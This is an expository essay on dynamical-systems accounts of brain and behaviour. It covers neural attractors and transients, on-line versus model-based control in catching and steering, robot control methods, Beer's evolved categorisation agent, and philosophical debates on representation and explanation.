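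Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) now use the term "approximate" line attractors in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*. The qualification applies to artificial networks too. In the network trained to judge motion or colour, Marraffa and colleagues found a slow curve instead of a line attractor, and this curve leads to a single stable point when there is no evidence.

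### Computing on the way

Mikhail Rabinovich, Ramón Huerta and Gilles Laurent argued in 2008 that brains can do useful computation without waiting to settle. One mechanism that Rabinovich proposed needs no attracting resting state at all. Take three groups of neurons with activities a, b and c:

da/dt = a(1 − a − 2b − 0.5c)

db/dt = b(1 − b − 2c − 0.5a)

dc/dt = c(1 − c − 2a − 0.5b)

When the first group is fully active and the others are nearly silent, b grows at a rate of 0.5 and c shrinks at a rate of 1. The second group therefore takes over, then the third, then the first again. The system approaches each of these states from most directions and leaves in one, towards the next state. None of the states is an attractor, yet the order is completely reliable, even with a little noise. If b is at 0.001 when the first group takes over, it needs roughly 14 time units to grow large. If b is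 ten times smaller, it needs about 5 more, so a little noise has a large effect on the timing.

The best-known evidence that transients matter comes from locusts. Mazor and Laurent (2005) presented five odours for between 0.3 and 10 seconds and recorded from the neurons that carry smell information onward from the first relay in the brain. Activity changed for one to two seconds, held steady for at least eight, then took a few seconds to return to baseline after the odour ended. The steady states differed from odour to odour, but the odours were easiest to tell apart while the activity was changing. The neurons that receive these signals responded least during the steady state.

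So the locust has a fixed point for each odour while the odour lasts, but the rest of its brain seems to make little use of it. This is good evidence against assuming that the settled state carries the information, but weaker evidence that the relay's own dynamics create the transient. Baranidharan Raman and colleagues reported in 2010 that the receptor neurons in the antenna already respond with varied patterns over time, so part of the transient must come from them.

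Something similar may happen in decisions. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fits a recurrent network to large-scale recordings and separates the directions in state space that encode the stimulus, choice or movement from the others. Activity in those other directions, which many analyses discard, drove the network's decisions through temporary amplification. As with other fitted networks, a different set of connections might reproduce the recordings equally well.

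### Rotation or sequence?

In 2012 Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates during a reach, although the arm makes a single movement and does not repeat it. In the plane where they saw this most clearly, activity roughly follows:

dx/dt = −ωy

dy/dt = ωx

Here ω is the speed of rotation. All reaches follow the same rule from different starting states. On this account, preparing a reach means putting the population into the right starting state, and its dynamics then generate the pattern that the muscles need.

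Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues objected in 2019 that neurons firing one after another would look the same. Suppose one neuron fires at 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 and 0 spikes per second at six successive moments, and a second neuron does the same one step later, at 0, 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0. Plotted against each other, the two rates trace a loop from (0, 0) through (5, 0), (10, 5), (5, 10) and (0, 5) back to (0, 0). A timer that triggered the two neurons in turn would produce this loop even if they were not connected.

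Gamaleldin Elsayed and Cunningham had already answered part of this in 2017. They generated artificial data that matched the recordings in how activity was correlated across time, neurons and types of reach but were otherwise random. The artificial data rotated less than the real activity, so smoothness and correlation are not enough to explain the rotation. However, the comparison doesn't rule out an orderly sequence of activity, because such a sequence isn't random. A better reply to Lebedev is that different reaches start at different points in the cycle, and the preparatory activity predicts which point. A fixed sequence would start every reach in the same way, and a sequence that changed with the preparation would be hard to distinguish from the dynamics Churchland and colleagues proposed.

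Even if the rotation is real, it may not originate in the motor cortex. Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues showed in 2020 that when they disrupted input from the thalamus while a mouse was reaching for food, the cortical pattern broke down and the reach failed. Hari Kalidindi and colleagues reported in 2021 that activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the limb, also rotates. They found rotation in artificial networks without internal feedback too, as long as the networks received signals from the simulated arm they were controlling. The motor cortex therefore needs continuing input to produce its pattern, and the rotation may belong to a loop that includes the arm.

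Researchers can also perturb neural activity by training the animal to break the pattern itself. Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues (2025) let monkeys move a cursor directly with the activity of their motor cortex. Activity took one path through state space when the cursor went from A to B and another when it went from B to A. The researchers then displayed the activity so that the monkeys could see these paths, and rewarded them for following one backwards, but the monkeys could not do it. If the paths were only a habit, or a product of the way the researchers plotted the data, the monkeys should have made some progress. This is strong evidence that something constrains the order of the states, although more practice might loosen the constraint. The experiment doesn't show how much of the constraint comes from connections within the motor cortex and how much from signals arriving from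 elsewhere.

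## Is fast action controlled by coupling or by internal models?

Signals from the eyes and limbs take time to affect the muscles. A baseball outfielder, for example, needs about 200 milliseconds to react to what he sees. Anyone who acts only on these signals is responding to a situation that has already changed, and researchers disagree about how the brain copes with this.

Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, describes two approaches. In on-line control, which goes back to James Gibson, current visual information steers the movement from start to finish. In model-based control, the brain uses an internal model, a representation that mimics the body or the world, to predict what will happen. Engineers developed control with internal models to compensate for delays in feedback.

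A simple equation shows why they wanted it. Suppose a controller reduces an error x in proportion to the error it observed 0.2 seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − 0.2)

If k is above about 1.8 per second, the controller overshoots because it keeps correcting an error that is already gone. Above about 7.9, the swings grow until it loses control. A controller with an accurate internal model can combine the old observation with the commands it has sent since, estimate the present error and correct it more strongly. Supporters of on-line control can reply that gentle corrections are enough for many tasks if people use the right information.

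### Steering past an obstacle

Fajen, Warren and colleagues (2003), in *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, had people walk freely in a virtual environment and measured how they turned towards goals and away from obstacles. Their equation describes the heading φ of someone who walks at a constant speed:

d²φ/dt² = −b·dφ/dt − K(φ − G)(e^(−c₁p) + c₂) + R(φ − O)e^(−c₃|φ − O|)e^(−c₄q)

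The left side is the acceleration of the turn. The term with b is damping, which opposes turning. G is the direction of the goal and p its distance in metres. The goal acts like a spring, pulling harder as the angle between the heading and the goal grows. The pull is also stronger for near goals, but c₂ keeps it from vanishing for distant ones. O and q are the direction and distance of the obstacle. The obstacle term has the opposite sign, so it pushes the heading away from the obstacle. This push weakens as the obstacle gets farther away or farther to one side of the heading. Each additional obstacle adds another term of this kind.

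With angles in radians, the best fit to people's paths was b = 3.25, K = 7.5, c₁ = c₂ = 0.4, R = 198, c₃ = 6.5 and c₄ = 0.8. Suppose the goal is 7 metres away and 15 degrees to the right of the walker's heading, and an obstacle stands 4 metres away, a little to the left of the goal. The route then depends on where exactly the obstacle is:

| | Obstacle 11° to the right | Obstacle 3° to the right |
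|---|---|---|
| Goal's pull at the start (degrees/s²) | 52 to the right | 52 to the right |
| Obstacle's push at the start (degrees/s²) | 25 to the left | 17 to the left |
| Distance from the obstacle when a heading to its left becomes an attractor | about 3.6 m | about 2.5 m |
| Route | Left of the obstacle | Right of the obstacle |

In both cases the goal's pull is stronger at first, so the walker turns right. As the walker approaches the obstacle, the obstacle's push grows, and a saddle-node bifurcation creates a new attractor to the left of the obstacle. With the obstacle at 11 degrees, this happens within the first half-metre, while the walker is still heading well to the left of the obstacle, and the new attractor keeps the walker on that side. With the obstacle at 3 degrees, the attractor appears about a metre later. By then the walker has turned past the obstacle, which now pushes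 the heading further to the right. The equation therefore produces a route without any step in which routes are compared.

Fajen and colleagues fitted the equation to data from people approaching one goal or avoiding one obstacle, and it reproduced both closely (r² of about 0.98). They then used it to predict which side of an obstacle people would choose in new scenes. As predicted, people took the inside route more often when the obstacle was farther to the side of the goal and when the goal was nearer. But people switched to the inside route when the obstacle and goal were 2 to 4 degrees apart, while the model didn't switch until they were 7 to 10 degrees apart. Doubling c₄ removed this discrepancy.

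The model therefore predicted both trends but not the switching point, and the corrected value comes from fitting the model to the data. Fajen and colleagues suggest that people had adapted to the earlier experiments, in which they never had to cross in front of an obstacle. If so, the parameters change with experience, and the theory needs to explain how.

In simulations with ten randomly placed obstacles, the model always reached the goal without a collision. But if obstacles stand at equal angles on either side, their repulsive effects cancel, and the walker may head into a gap that is too narrow. The walker must also be able to see the goal, and Fajen and colleagues expect finding a way through a maze to require more knowledge of the surroundings.

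The steering equation also takes the goal as given. *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size* (Strickland and Bernoff, 2026) models an animal's choice among several targets as a bifurcation in a ring of neurons that represent directions. With two targets, the model reproduces the bifurcations found in animal experiments. Experimenters could test its prediction that an animal whose movements contain little noise will strongly favour the middle of three targets.

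### Catching a fly ball

An outfielder might predict where a ball will land and run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out an alternative. The fielder can watch the tangent of the ball's elevation angle, which is its height above the eyes divided by its horizontal distance. Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds and lands 40 metres from the bat. Without air resistance, a fielder who stands still would see these tangents:

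| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m too far forward | 0.59 | 1.31 | 2.94 |
| Where the ball will land | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 5 m too far back | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The tangent rises at a steady rate only for a fielder in the right place to catch the ball. A fielder who backs up whenever the rise speeds up and runs forward whenever it slows down will therefore meet the ball. This strategy, optical acceleration cancellation, requires no knowledge of gravity or of the ball's distance. Another proposal is that fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line.

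When a ball flies normally, all three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths. To test the theories against each other, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to change a ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, which made its path physically impossible. Twelve varsity baseball and softball players ran after the balls in a room about 12 metres square (Brown University, 2010). They moved forward and back as optical acceleration cancellation predicts. A fielder who had worked out the landing place at the start would have kept running towards it.

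Fielders' eye movements also count against a single early prediction. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014) explain in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* that a fielder who can predict the landing place early does not need to watch the rest of the flight. But according to *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, fielders keep watching, even when the ball flies overhead. The same paper argues that fielders do not use optical acceleration to judge whether they can reach a ball, so the strategy explains how they run but not how they decide whether to run.

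However, a fielder who watched the ball continuously to keep updating a prediction would also respond when the ball changed course. The 2009 experiment is therefore strong evidence only against the idea that fielders predict once and then run.

### Hiding the target

If an internal model guides movement, people should be able to continue a movement for a while without seeing. In *Intercepting a moving target* (2017), Zhao and Warren summarise their 2015 review of experiments that tested this. Performance in catching, reaching, driving and walking fell quickly once people could no longer see. People who had looked at a target up to 9 metres away could walk to it with their eyes closed about as well as with them open, but at 12 metres or more they became much less precise. Drivers who lost sight of the road while changing lanes failed to straighten up in the new lane, even when they learned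 the result after every trial.

Zhao and Warren then had ten people walk to intercept a moving target that became blurred or disappeared partway through the trial. People did worst when the target was hidden, and their steering corrections no longer helped. If they had kept updating an internal model from what they saw, they might have done better with a hidden target than with a very blurred one, because a very blurred target could mislead the model, while a hidden one would leave the earlier, accurate model in place.

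This is good evidence that people do not normally rely on a model that stays accurate for seconds, but weaker evidence about whether they use predictions that only have to bridge a 200-millisecond delay. Zhao argues that a rapidly fading model is untestable, because it predicts the same decline as on-line control when the target disappears. But experimenters can also test such a model by leaving the target visible and changing how it moves, so that a prediction based on past experience would be wrong.

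In 2009, Gabriel Diaz, Flip Phillips and Brett Fajen had people try to intercept a target that usually sped up partway through a trial. People learned to speed up before it did. This does not fit the constant bearing strategy, in which a person adjusts speed or heading to keep the target in the same direction, which puts them on a collision course with it. The data fitted a model that kept the bearing constant for a point 0.5 to 1 second in the future. But people missed nearly half the targets, so they had not learned to predict the target's movement very accurately.

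### Expecting gravity

The best evidence for internal models comes from experiments on gravity. In 2001 Joseph McIntyre, Myrka Zago and colleagues reported that astronauts in orbit tensed their arms too early when catching a ball that moved at a constant speed from "above". They behaved as if the ball would accelerate as it does on Earth, although they could see that it did not. *Catching What We Can't See* reports that people also mistimed simulated fly balls, responding too early when the simulation had no gravity and too late when gravity was doubled. Some of these errors occurred even when the ball was visible throughout, although there were also signs of feedback control.

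Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, applied this idea to running. In their model, the fielder keeps updating an estimate of the time left, which at the start of the flight is:

time left = 2 × ball's diameter × rate at which its elevation angle rises / (gravity × ball's angular size)

The fielder also estimates where the ball will land and moves at the speed needed to get there in time. If the gravity acting on the ball is 10 per cent stronger than Earth's but the fielder assumes Earth's, the fielder will expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.85 seconds.

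The experiment simulated balls launched 40 metres away that landed 3 metres from where the person stood, with gravity at 90, 100 or 110 per cent of Earth's. In the 11 people whose data were used, stronger gravity bent the running paths away from the ball, as if people thought they had more time. The predictive model reproduced this, but optical acceleration cancellation did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The two accounts make nearly the same predictions when gravity doesn't change, so Fink, Foo and Warren could not have distinguished them.

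This seriously challenges the simplest coupling account, but the predictive model fitted best with a weight of only 0.19 on Earth's gravity and 0.81 on the simulated gravity. With those weights, the 3.5-second flight in the example seems to last 3.56 seconds. While people could see the ball, they evidently relied mostly on what they saw. When the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and they had to press a button as it landed, the weight on expectations rose to about 0.5. The runs were also short, and people never learned whether they had been in the right place, which might have encouraged more guessing than real fielding does.

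Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Zhao reserves "internal model" for something that imitates an external process and does not count knowledge of a constant such as gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner prefer the interpretation that the visual system is suited to Earth's gravity without representing it as a probability. But their simulated fielder calculates where the ball will land and runs there. If people do this too, they use an internal model in the ordinary sense, even though they constantly correct it using what they currently see.

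### Heuristics as optimal control

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated catcher an internal model of the ball's flight, a reaction delay, and noisy vision that was best at the centre of gaze. At every step, the catcher planned a series of movements to get as close to the ball as possible with the least uncertainty and effort, made the first one, and then planned again.

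In one simulation, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing place. The catcher ran so that the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose steadily and the bearing stayed nearly constant, although the program did not measure those angles. People who run this way may therefore be following Chapman's strategy, or they may be predicting the ball's flight and choosing their movements well.

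When the ball flew over the simulated catcher's head too fast to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted and looked back later. The heuristics fail here because the catcher loses sight of the ball. The best outfielders sometimes do the same. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a deep fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown University's account suggests he may have been lucky, whereas Belousov and colleagues would expect a good fielder to run that way.

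They also varied noise and delay, and found that prediction became more useful when the reaction delay was long compared with the flight and the internal model was reliable. A 200-millisecond delay matters little in a 3-second flight but a lot to a baseball catcher, who often has to act within a fraction of a second. This is a plausible explanation of why outfielders seem to steer by sight while people making faster catches anticipate. However, Belousov and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and even if a strategy is optimal, the brain may not find it by optimising. A fielder could instead learn the heuristic by practice and use it only where it works.

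### Walking without a controller

Robots allow a different kind of test because their builders know what is inside them. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and the slope replaces the energy the machine loses when a foot hits the ground.

A simplified model shows why the gait is stable. Suppose the machine has energy E just after one footfall, gains a fixed amount D by going downhill during the next step, and then loses 30 per cent of its energy at the next footfall:

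E after the next step = 0.7 × (E + D)

The energy settles at about 2.3D. If a bump adds or removes energy, the difference shrinks by 30 per cent with each step, so it halves in about two steps. The steady gait is a limit cycle. The machine returns to it after a small disturbance, much as Watt's governor corrects an engine's speed without calculating anything, but it falls over after a large disturbance.

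Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, use passive walkers to argue that the form of walking comes largely from how a body is built. They are right that a controller need not specify every joint movement. But people also stop, turn and step over things, which these machines can't do. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues built versions that walked on level ground using small motors, which still needed some control. One used about as much energy as a person, relative to its weight and the distance it walked.

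Mechanics alone can keep a ball bouncing steadily on a racket. If the racket is slowing down when it meets the ball, a bounce that goes too high corrects itself, because the ball comes down later, when the racket is moving more slowly and hits it more gently. Warren (2013) reports that people bouncing a ball combine this passive stability with adjustments based on what they perceive.

### Attractors in robot control

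A robot arm usually needs to move in a particular way and not only to reach the right place. In 2002 Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal taught a humanoid robot tennis swings with a method now known as dynamic movement primitives. In a common form, the equations for one joint are:

τ²·d²x/dt² = α[β(x₀ − x) − τ·dx/dt] + f(s)

τ·ds/dt = −κs

Here x is the joint's position, x₀ is its target, and τ sets the duration. Without f(s), the first equation describes a damped spring like the one in the task-dynamic model of speech, and x₀ is a point attractor. f(s) is a learned push that shapes the movement. It is proportional to s, which starts at 1 and decays towards 0, so the push fades and the joint always ends at the target. If κ is 4.6, s falls to 1 per cent of its starting value after a time τ.

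To teach the robot a swing, an engineer records a person's movement, calculates the push that would have been needed at each moment, and fits f to those values. The robot can then make the same swing faster by lowering τ, or aim it at a different target by changing x₀.

The method combines both sides of the dispute. The attractor corrects disturbances, but f is a stored pattern, much like a motor program, and s is a clock that runs independently of the arm. If someone holds the arm still, s keeps falling, and once released, the arm moves to its target without following the learned shape. Engineers can fix this by slowing s whenever the arm falls behind, which couples the clock to the body.

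Robots based on dynamic field theory use attractors to choose the target as well. In *Reaching for objects* (Schöner, Tekülve and Zibner, 2019), a peak of activation selects an object, and other fields convert its location into a direction and distance from the hand. Neural oscillators then time the movement of a simulated arm. No script switches these processes on in turn. If the hand stops short, the remaining distance produces another movement, as in young infants, who often reach in several stages. The model also uses a copy of its movement commands to track the hand, so even this dynamical account does not rely only on current sensation.

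Attractor control contrasts with the older approach of sensing, building a model, planning a path and then acting. In the late 1970s, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart calculated for 10 to 15 minutes for every metre it moved, and anything that changed in the meantime made its plan outdated. Fajen and colleagues used their steering equation to steer a mobile robot without a planned path. But the contrast is now less sharp, because modern planners can replan many times a second, as Belousov's simulated catcher does. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *attractor dynamics approach* likewise notes that engineers can use attractors for heading direction with or without a sense-plan-act system.

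### Learned controllers

Many robots of 2025 and 2026 use neural networks that learn from demonstrations or from practice in simulation. Networks that control legged robots typically issue new joint commands about 50 times a second from the latest sensor readings, which resembles on-line control. A network with a memory of recent readings may also learn to estimate things the robot can't sense directly, such as how slippery the ground is, even though nobody builds an internal model into it.

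π0.5, a controller that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, takes camera images and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom". It first produces a short phrase for the next step, such as picking up a pillow, and then about one second of arm movements at a time. The phrase acts like a symbolic plan, while the movements are continuous.

Delay is a problem for these machines too, because a large network may need a tenth of a second or more to calculate the next movements. In 2025 Kevin Black and colleagues reduced the problem by having the network start calculating the next batch of commands while the robot was still carrying out the current one. The network treats the commands that will run in the meantime as fixed and makes the new ones continue smoothly from them. It therefore takes account of what the robot is about to do, without having to predict how the surroundings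 will change.

Other controllers do predict the world. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from video how scenes change, and a version trained on robot recordings compares the expected results of different actions before it moves an arm. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is acceptable for moving a cup but not for catching a ball. Faster computers will shorten that time, so this result from one method in 2025 doesn't show that internal models in general are too slow for fast action.

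### From robots to animals

A robot's success shows that its parts are enough for the task in the conditions tested, but not that an animal uses the same parts. The passive walker, the tennis-playing humanoid and the legged robot with a trained network all produce lifelike movement, but each does so by different means.

Robots also show that behaviour can mislead observers about what controls it. Wilson and Golonka describe small robots that gathered scattered blocks into heaps, as if tidying up. Their only rule was to turn away from obstacles, but they had no working sensor in front, so they pushed any block they met head-on until something else made them turn. An observer would have been wrong to infer that the robots aimed to tidy up, and someone who sees a steady optical angle may likewise be wrong to infer that the fielder is controlling it.

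A robot provides better evidence about animals when it leads to a new prediction. Barbara Webb built robots that found a singing male cricket as a female does, without storing his song or comparing him with other males. Each robot turned towards the side where the sound produced the stronger response. This suggested that the female is guided by the beginning of each chirp and does not listen to whole songs before choosing. Berthold Hedwig and Webb then found that real crickets start turning before they could have processed a whole song.

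## Do dynamical models explain, and can they do without representations?

Webb's robots found a singing cricket without storing its song. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) studies a simulated agent that sorts objects into kinds without an internal state for each kind, though it is harder to see how an agent could do this.

### An agent that catches circles

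The agent is a disc 30 units wide that moves left or right while objects fall towards it at 3 units of distance per unit of time. Its task is to catch circles, which are 30 units wide, and avoid diamonds, whose sides are 30 units long. Seven rays fan out above it over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input, which is stronger the closer the object is. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another and to two motor neurons. In general form, each neuron follows this equation:

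τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

The neuron's state is sᵢ, and its time constant τᵢ sets how slowly it responds. The function σ turns the state of each neuron j into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ sets how easily that neuron becomes active, the gain gⱼ sets how steeply its output rises, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of its connection to neuron i. The input from a ray is Iᵢ. The motor neurons push in opposite directions, and the agent's velocity is five times the difference between their outputs.

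An evolutionary algorithm varied the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain at random and favoured the networks that scored best. A network scored well if the agent finished close to circles and far from diamonds on 24 trials with different starting positions. Seven of 14 experiments produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. Beer analysed the best one, which after 80 generations scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. This agent always catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the body, network and scene are then symmetrical and so the agent does not move to either side.

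The agent first centres an object in its field of view and then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent moves away. Tests with other shapes showed that width mattered most. The agent caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided most wider ones, including the standard diamond, which is 42 units across.

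Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or vice versa, as it fell to find out when the agent decides. A swap could have no effect at one moment but reverse the outcome slightly later. The response became stable only when the movement was nearly complete. By contrast, Luo and colleagues' rats seemed to commit to a choice at a particular moment and ignore later clicks.

### No neuron for "circle"

To explain the sweeps, Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if an object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. In some regions of the resulting map, the agent would move to centre the object, in others it would move away, and around the midline it would stand still.

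The neurons take time to respond, so the agent's actual velocity lags behind the map. The agent overshoots the midline, reaches a centring region on the other side and turns back. Shortening the interneurons' time constants, which reduces the lag, made the agent much worse at its task.

A circle eventually enters the still region when the agent has too little of this "neuronal inertia" to continue past it. The regions are larger and reach higher for wider objects. The top of a diamond's still region rises in proportion to the diamond's width, so it is 41 per cent higher for the standard diamond than for one as wide as the circle. The surrounding avoidance regions also grow and drive the agent away before it can settle.

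This analysis explained why the agent caught some objects about 40 units wide although it avoided slightly narrower ones. Paths from the left and right cross three times and, for circles, merge at what would be the fourth crossing. As width increases, they merge at the third instead. Beer reasoned that at still greater widths the paths would merge at the second crossing and then at the first, and that the agent should catch those objects too. It did catch diamonds between about 48 and 54 units wide and, increasingly, those wider than 59.

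He also made a prediction about the connection through which interneuron 12 inhibits interneuron 9. Interneuron 9 drives the agent's movement, and this inhibition ends the agent's last sweep across a circle. When he cut the connection just as the circle reached the still region, the agent swept past and avoided the circle.

Most of the interneurons are active several times during both circle and diamond trials. Beer found no circle detector or corner detector, and no combination of neural activity that represented width. The agent can tell the shapes apart only because it and the object keep moving. When the object is held still at a height of 50 units, the agent centres a diamond and avoids a circle, the reverse of what it evolved to do.

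### Would the method have found a representation?

In one of several commentaries the journal printed, Bullock (2003) asked what a representation would look like from a dynamical perspective, and whether finding one would require new techniques. This matters because failing to find a representation is informative only if the method could have found one.

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) define a measure of representation, R, as the information that internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors currently supply. If a block drifts left or right equally often and the current sensor reading fits both directions, a unit that is on for left and off for right contributes one bit. Copying a sensor adds nothing to R, so a camera has no representations under this definition.

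They tested the measure on a variant of Beer's task. Blocks fell diagonally past four sensors with a gap in the middle, and agents had to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings identified a block's size. R increased as the agents evolved, so selection favoured agents that retained information their sensors no longer supplied. The diagonal motion and the gap in the sensors made memory more useful than in Beer's task, so the two results don't conflict. R by itself doesn't show that a network uses the information an observer can find in it.

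In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark asked about an agent that knows the right answer and still does the wrong thing. People read a sign saying "Do not flush" and flush anyway, realising their mistake as they do it. A child playing the circle game could know at once that a move was wrong but be unable to correct it. Beer's agent cannot make this kind of mistake, because a single network controls its movement, and that movement is its only judgement. A dynamicist could build an agent with separate networks for judging and moving, but the judging network would then carry the right answer while the body did something else, which is close to what most people mean by a representation.

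In *Mind/body problems?*, de Pinedo and Noble argue that it is a mistake to look for knowledge inside the head. They regard knowledge and meaning as features of the agent and its surroundings together, and they think Beer could keep both terms without accepting inner symbols. They add that someone who had only the equations would struggle to see that the agent catches circles. This is a good reason to keep describing what the whole agent does, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the agent when the relevant object is gone.

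### Does the governor represent engine speed?

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms on Watt's governor represents the engine's speed, and Bechtel argued that it does. Hutson (2021) goes through their arguments in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*.

Van Gelder argued that if the governor worked by representing speed, it would make most sense to describe it that way. Bechtel thought people already do, without noticing. In his view, the connection between the angle of the governor's arms and the engine's speed is so simple that people see it directly, and they couldn't understand why the governor works without grasping it.

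Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the valve uses the angle as an indicator of speed. Van Gelder then objected that the two are not even properly correlated, because the arms lag. Bechtel called this misrepresentation, which is still a form of representation. That reply assumes that the arms are supposed to track the speed, since otherwise the lag would not be an error, but Bechtel can fairly say that Watt designed them to do so.

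Van Gelder's last argument was that "standing for" is too simple to describe the relation between two things that continuously affect each other. Bechtel saw no reason why a representation could not be coupled to what it represents.

Hutson suspects that people hesitate to call the arm angle a representation because the arms physically push the valve instead of just carrying information to it. He proposes that something is a representation if its information can be separated from its physical form. The arms pass this test, because an electrical sensor and a motor could do the same job. But a bicycle chain, which carries information about pedalling speed to the back wheel, also passes.

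The philosopher John Haugeland required a representation to stand in for something that the senses do not currently supply. The answer therefore depends on the definition:

| What a representation must do | Who proposes it | Does the arm angle represent speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry information that another part uses | Bechtel | Yes |
| Carry information separable from its physical form | Hutson | Yes |
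| Carry information beyond what the sensors supply | Marstaller and colleagues | No, if the arms are the sensor |
| Stand in for something absent | Haugeland | No |
| Combine with other symbols according to rules | Symbolic theorists | No |

Van Gelder and Bechtel could agree on every fact about the governor and still disagree about whether it uses representations. Broad definitions make representations easy to find, so we learn little about how a system works by finding one.

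### When the object is gone

Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that the governor is a poor test because the engine is always connected to it. The tasks they called "representation-hungry" include those that concern absent or imaginary things, such as planning a journey, and those that require grouping physically dissimilar things, such as picking out everything valuable in a room.

Beer accepted that his circle task might not be "representation-hungry" enough, since the object was always in view. But he denied that memory requires representation. He argued that any system with internal state can respond differently to the same input depending on its past, and that almost every physical system has internal state. This is true, but a task can require a system to keep a trace of one particular thing, not just some trace of its past.

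Paul Williams, Beer and colleagues evolved agents to compare two objects that fell one after the other. The agent had to catch the second object if it was smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool* (2021) reports that one agent's position carried almost complete information about an object's size. This kind of memory can lie partly outside the network, as when someone leaves a letter by the door as a reminder to post it. Other agents relied much less on their bodies, according to *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences.

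In 2015 Beer and Williams analysed such an agent in two ways. This agent could only watch while the first object fell. They measured how much information each neuron carried about the object's size. If there are four equally likely sizes, a neuron that distinguishes all four carries two bits, and one that only separates the two larger sizes from the two smaller ones carries one bit. By repeating the measurement from moment to moment, they found which neurons still carried the information after the object had gone.

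For the dynamical analysis, they held the sensory input fixed at each moment and worked out where the network would settle. Early in the second object's fall, the network had one attractor. Later, a bifurcation produced two, and the trajectories separated into a group that led to a catch and a group that led to avoidance. One neuron carried the most information about relative size when these two groups were farthest apart.

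Beer and Williams concluded that the two analyses complement each other. Neither is a simplified version of the other, because a trajectory describes one trial, whereas measuring information requires comparing many. Together they show that the agent's neurons retain information about an object's size after the object is gone, and that the agent's response depends on this information. Clark and Toribio could reasonably call this a representation, and a radical dynamicist who rejects the term still has to accept that the agent keeps a specific record and acts on it.

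Symbolic descriptions can fit such agents too. In 2007 Phattanasri, Hillel Chiel and Beer evolved agents to learn which of two smells signalled edible food, a pairing that sometimes reversed. The state of one three-neuron network, sampled at the end of each smell and reward, fell into a few clusters. As with the one-bit memory, a small table of rules for moving between the clusters described the agent's normal behaviour. The researchers warned that the table summarised the dynamics but was not equivalent to them.

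### Laws and mechanisms

A model that fits the data perfectly might still only describe behavior, not explain it. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the particular circumstances. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued in 2008 that dynamical explanations work this way. For example, one can deduce from the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger coordination that someone should switch out of antiphase when their ratio b/a falls below 0.25.

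Philosophers have long objected that deducing a fact is not enough to explain it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre shadow implies a 10-metre flagpole, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. David Kaplan and Carl Craver therefore argued in 2011 that a model explains only if some of its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in a mechanism, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations. On their view, the finger model describes finger coordination very precisely but doesn't explain it, because its variable, relative phase, is not a part of the brain.

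Dynamicists can reply that the same equation describes how one person's fingers coordinate and how the legs of two people watching each other do. The mechanisms differ, so a list of parts would miss what the two cases have in common. The flagpole comparison is also less damaging than it looks, because the model includes a variable that affects the behavior. Speeding up the fingers makes people switch coordination patterns, whereas lengthening the shadow with a lamp doesn't make the pole taller.

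But researchers can't tell from the equation alone which systems it applies to. Pairs of people walking side by side did not switch as predicted, and researchers can't explain that exception without finding out how the walkers affect each other. The finger model therefore explains why a system coupled in a certain way switches, but not why fingers are coupled in that way and walkers apparently aren't.

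Carlos Zednik argued in 2011 that dynamical models do not all explain in the same way. He agreed that the finger model fits the covering-law account, but held that the model of infants' reaching errors and Beer's analysis of his agent describe mechanisms. The parts of these mechanisms interact to produce the behaviour, and some of them are outside the head.

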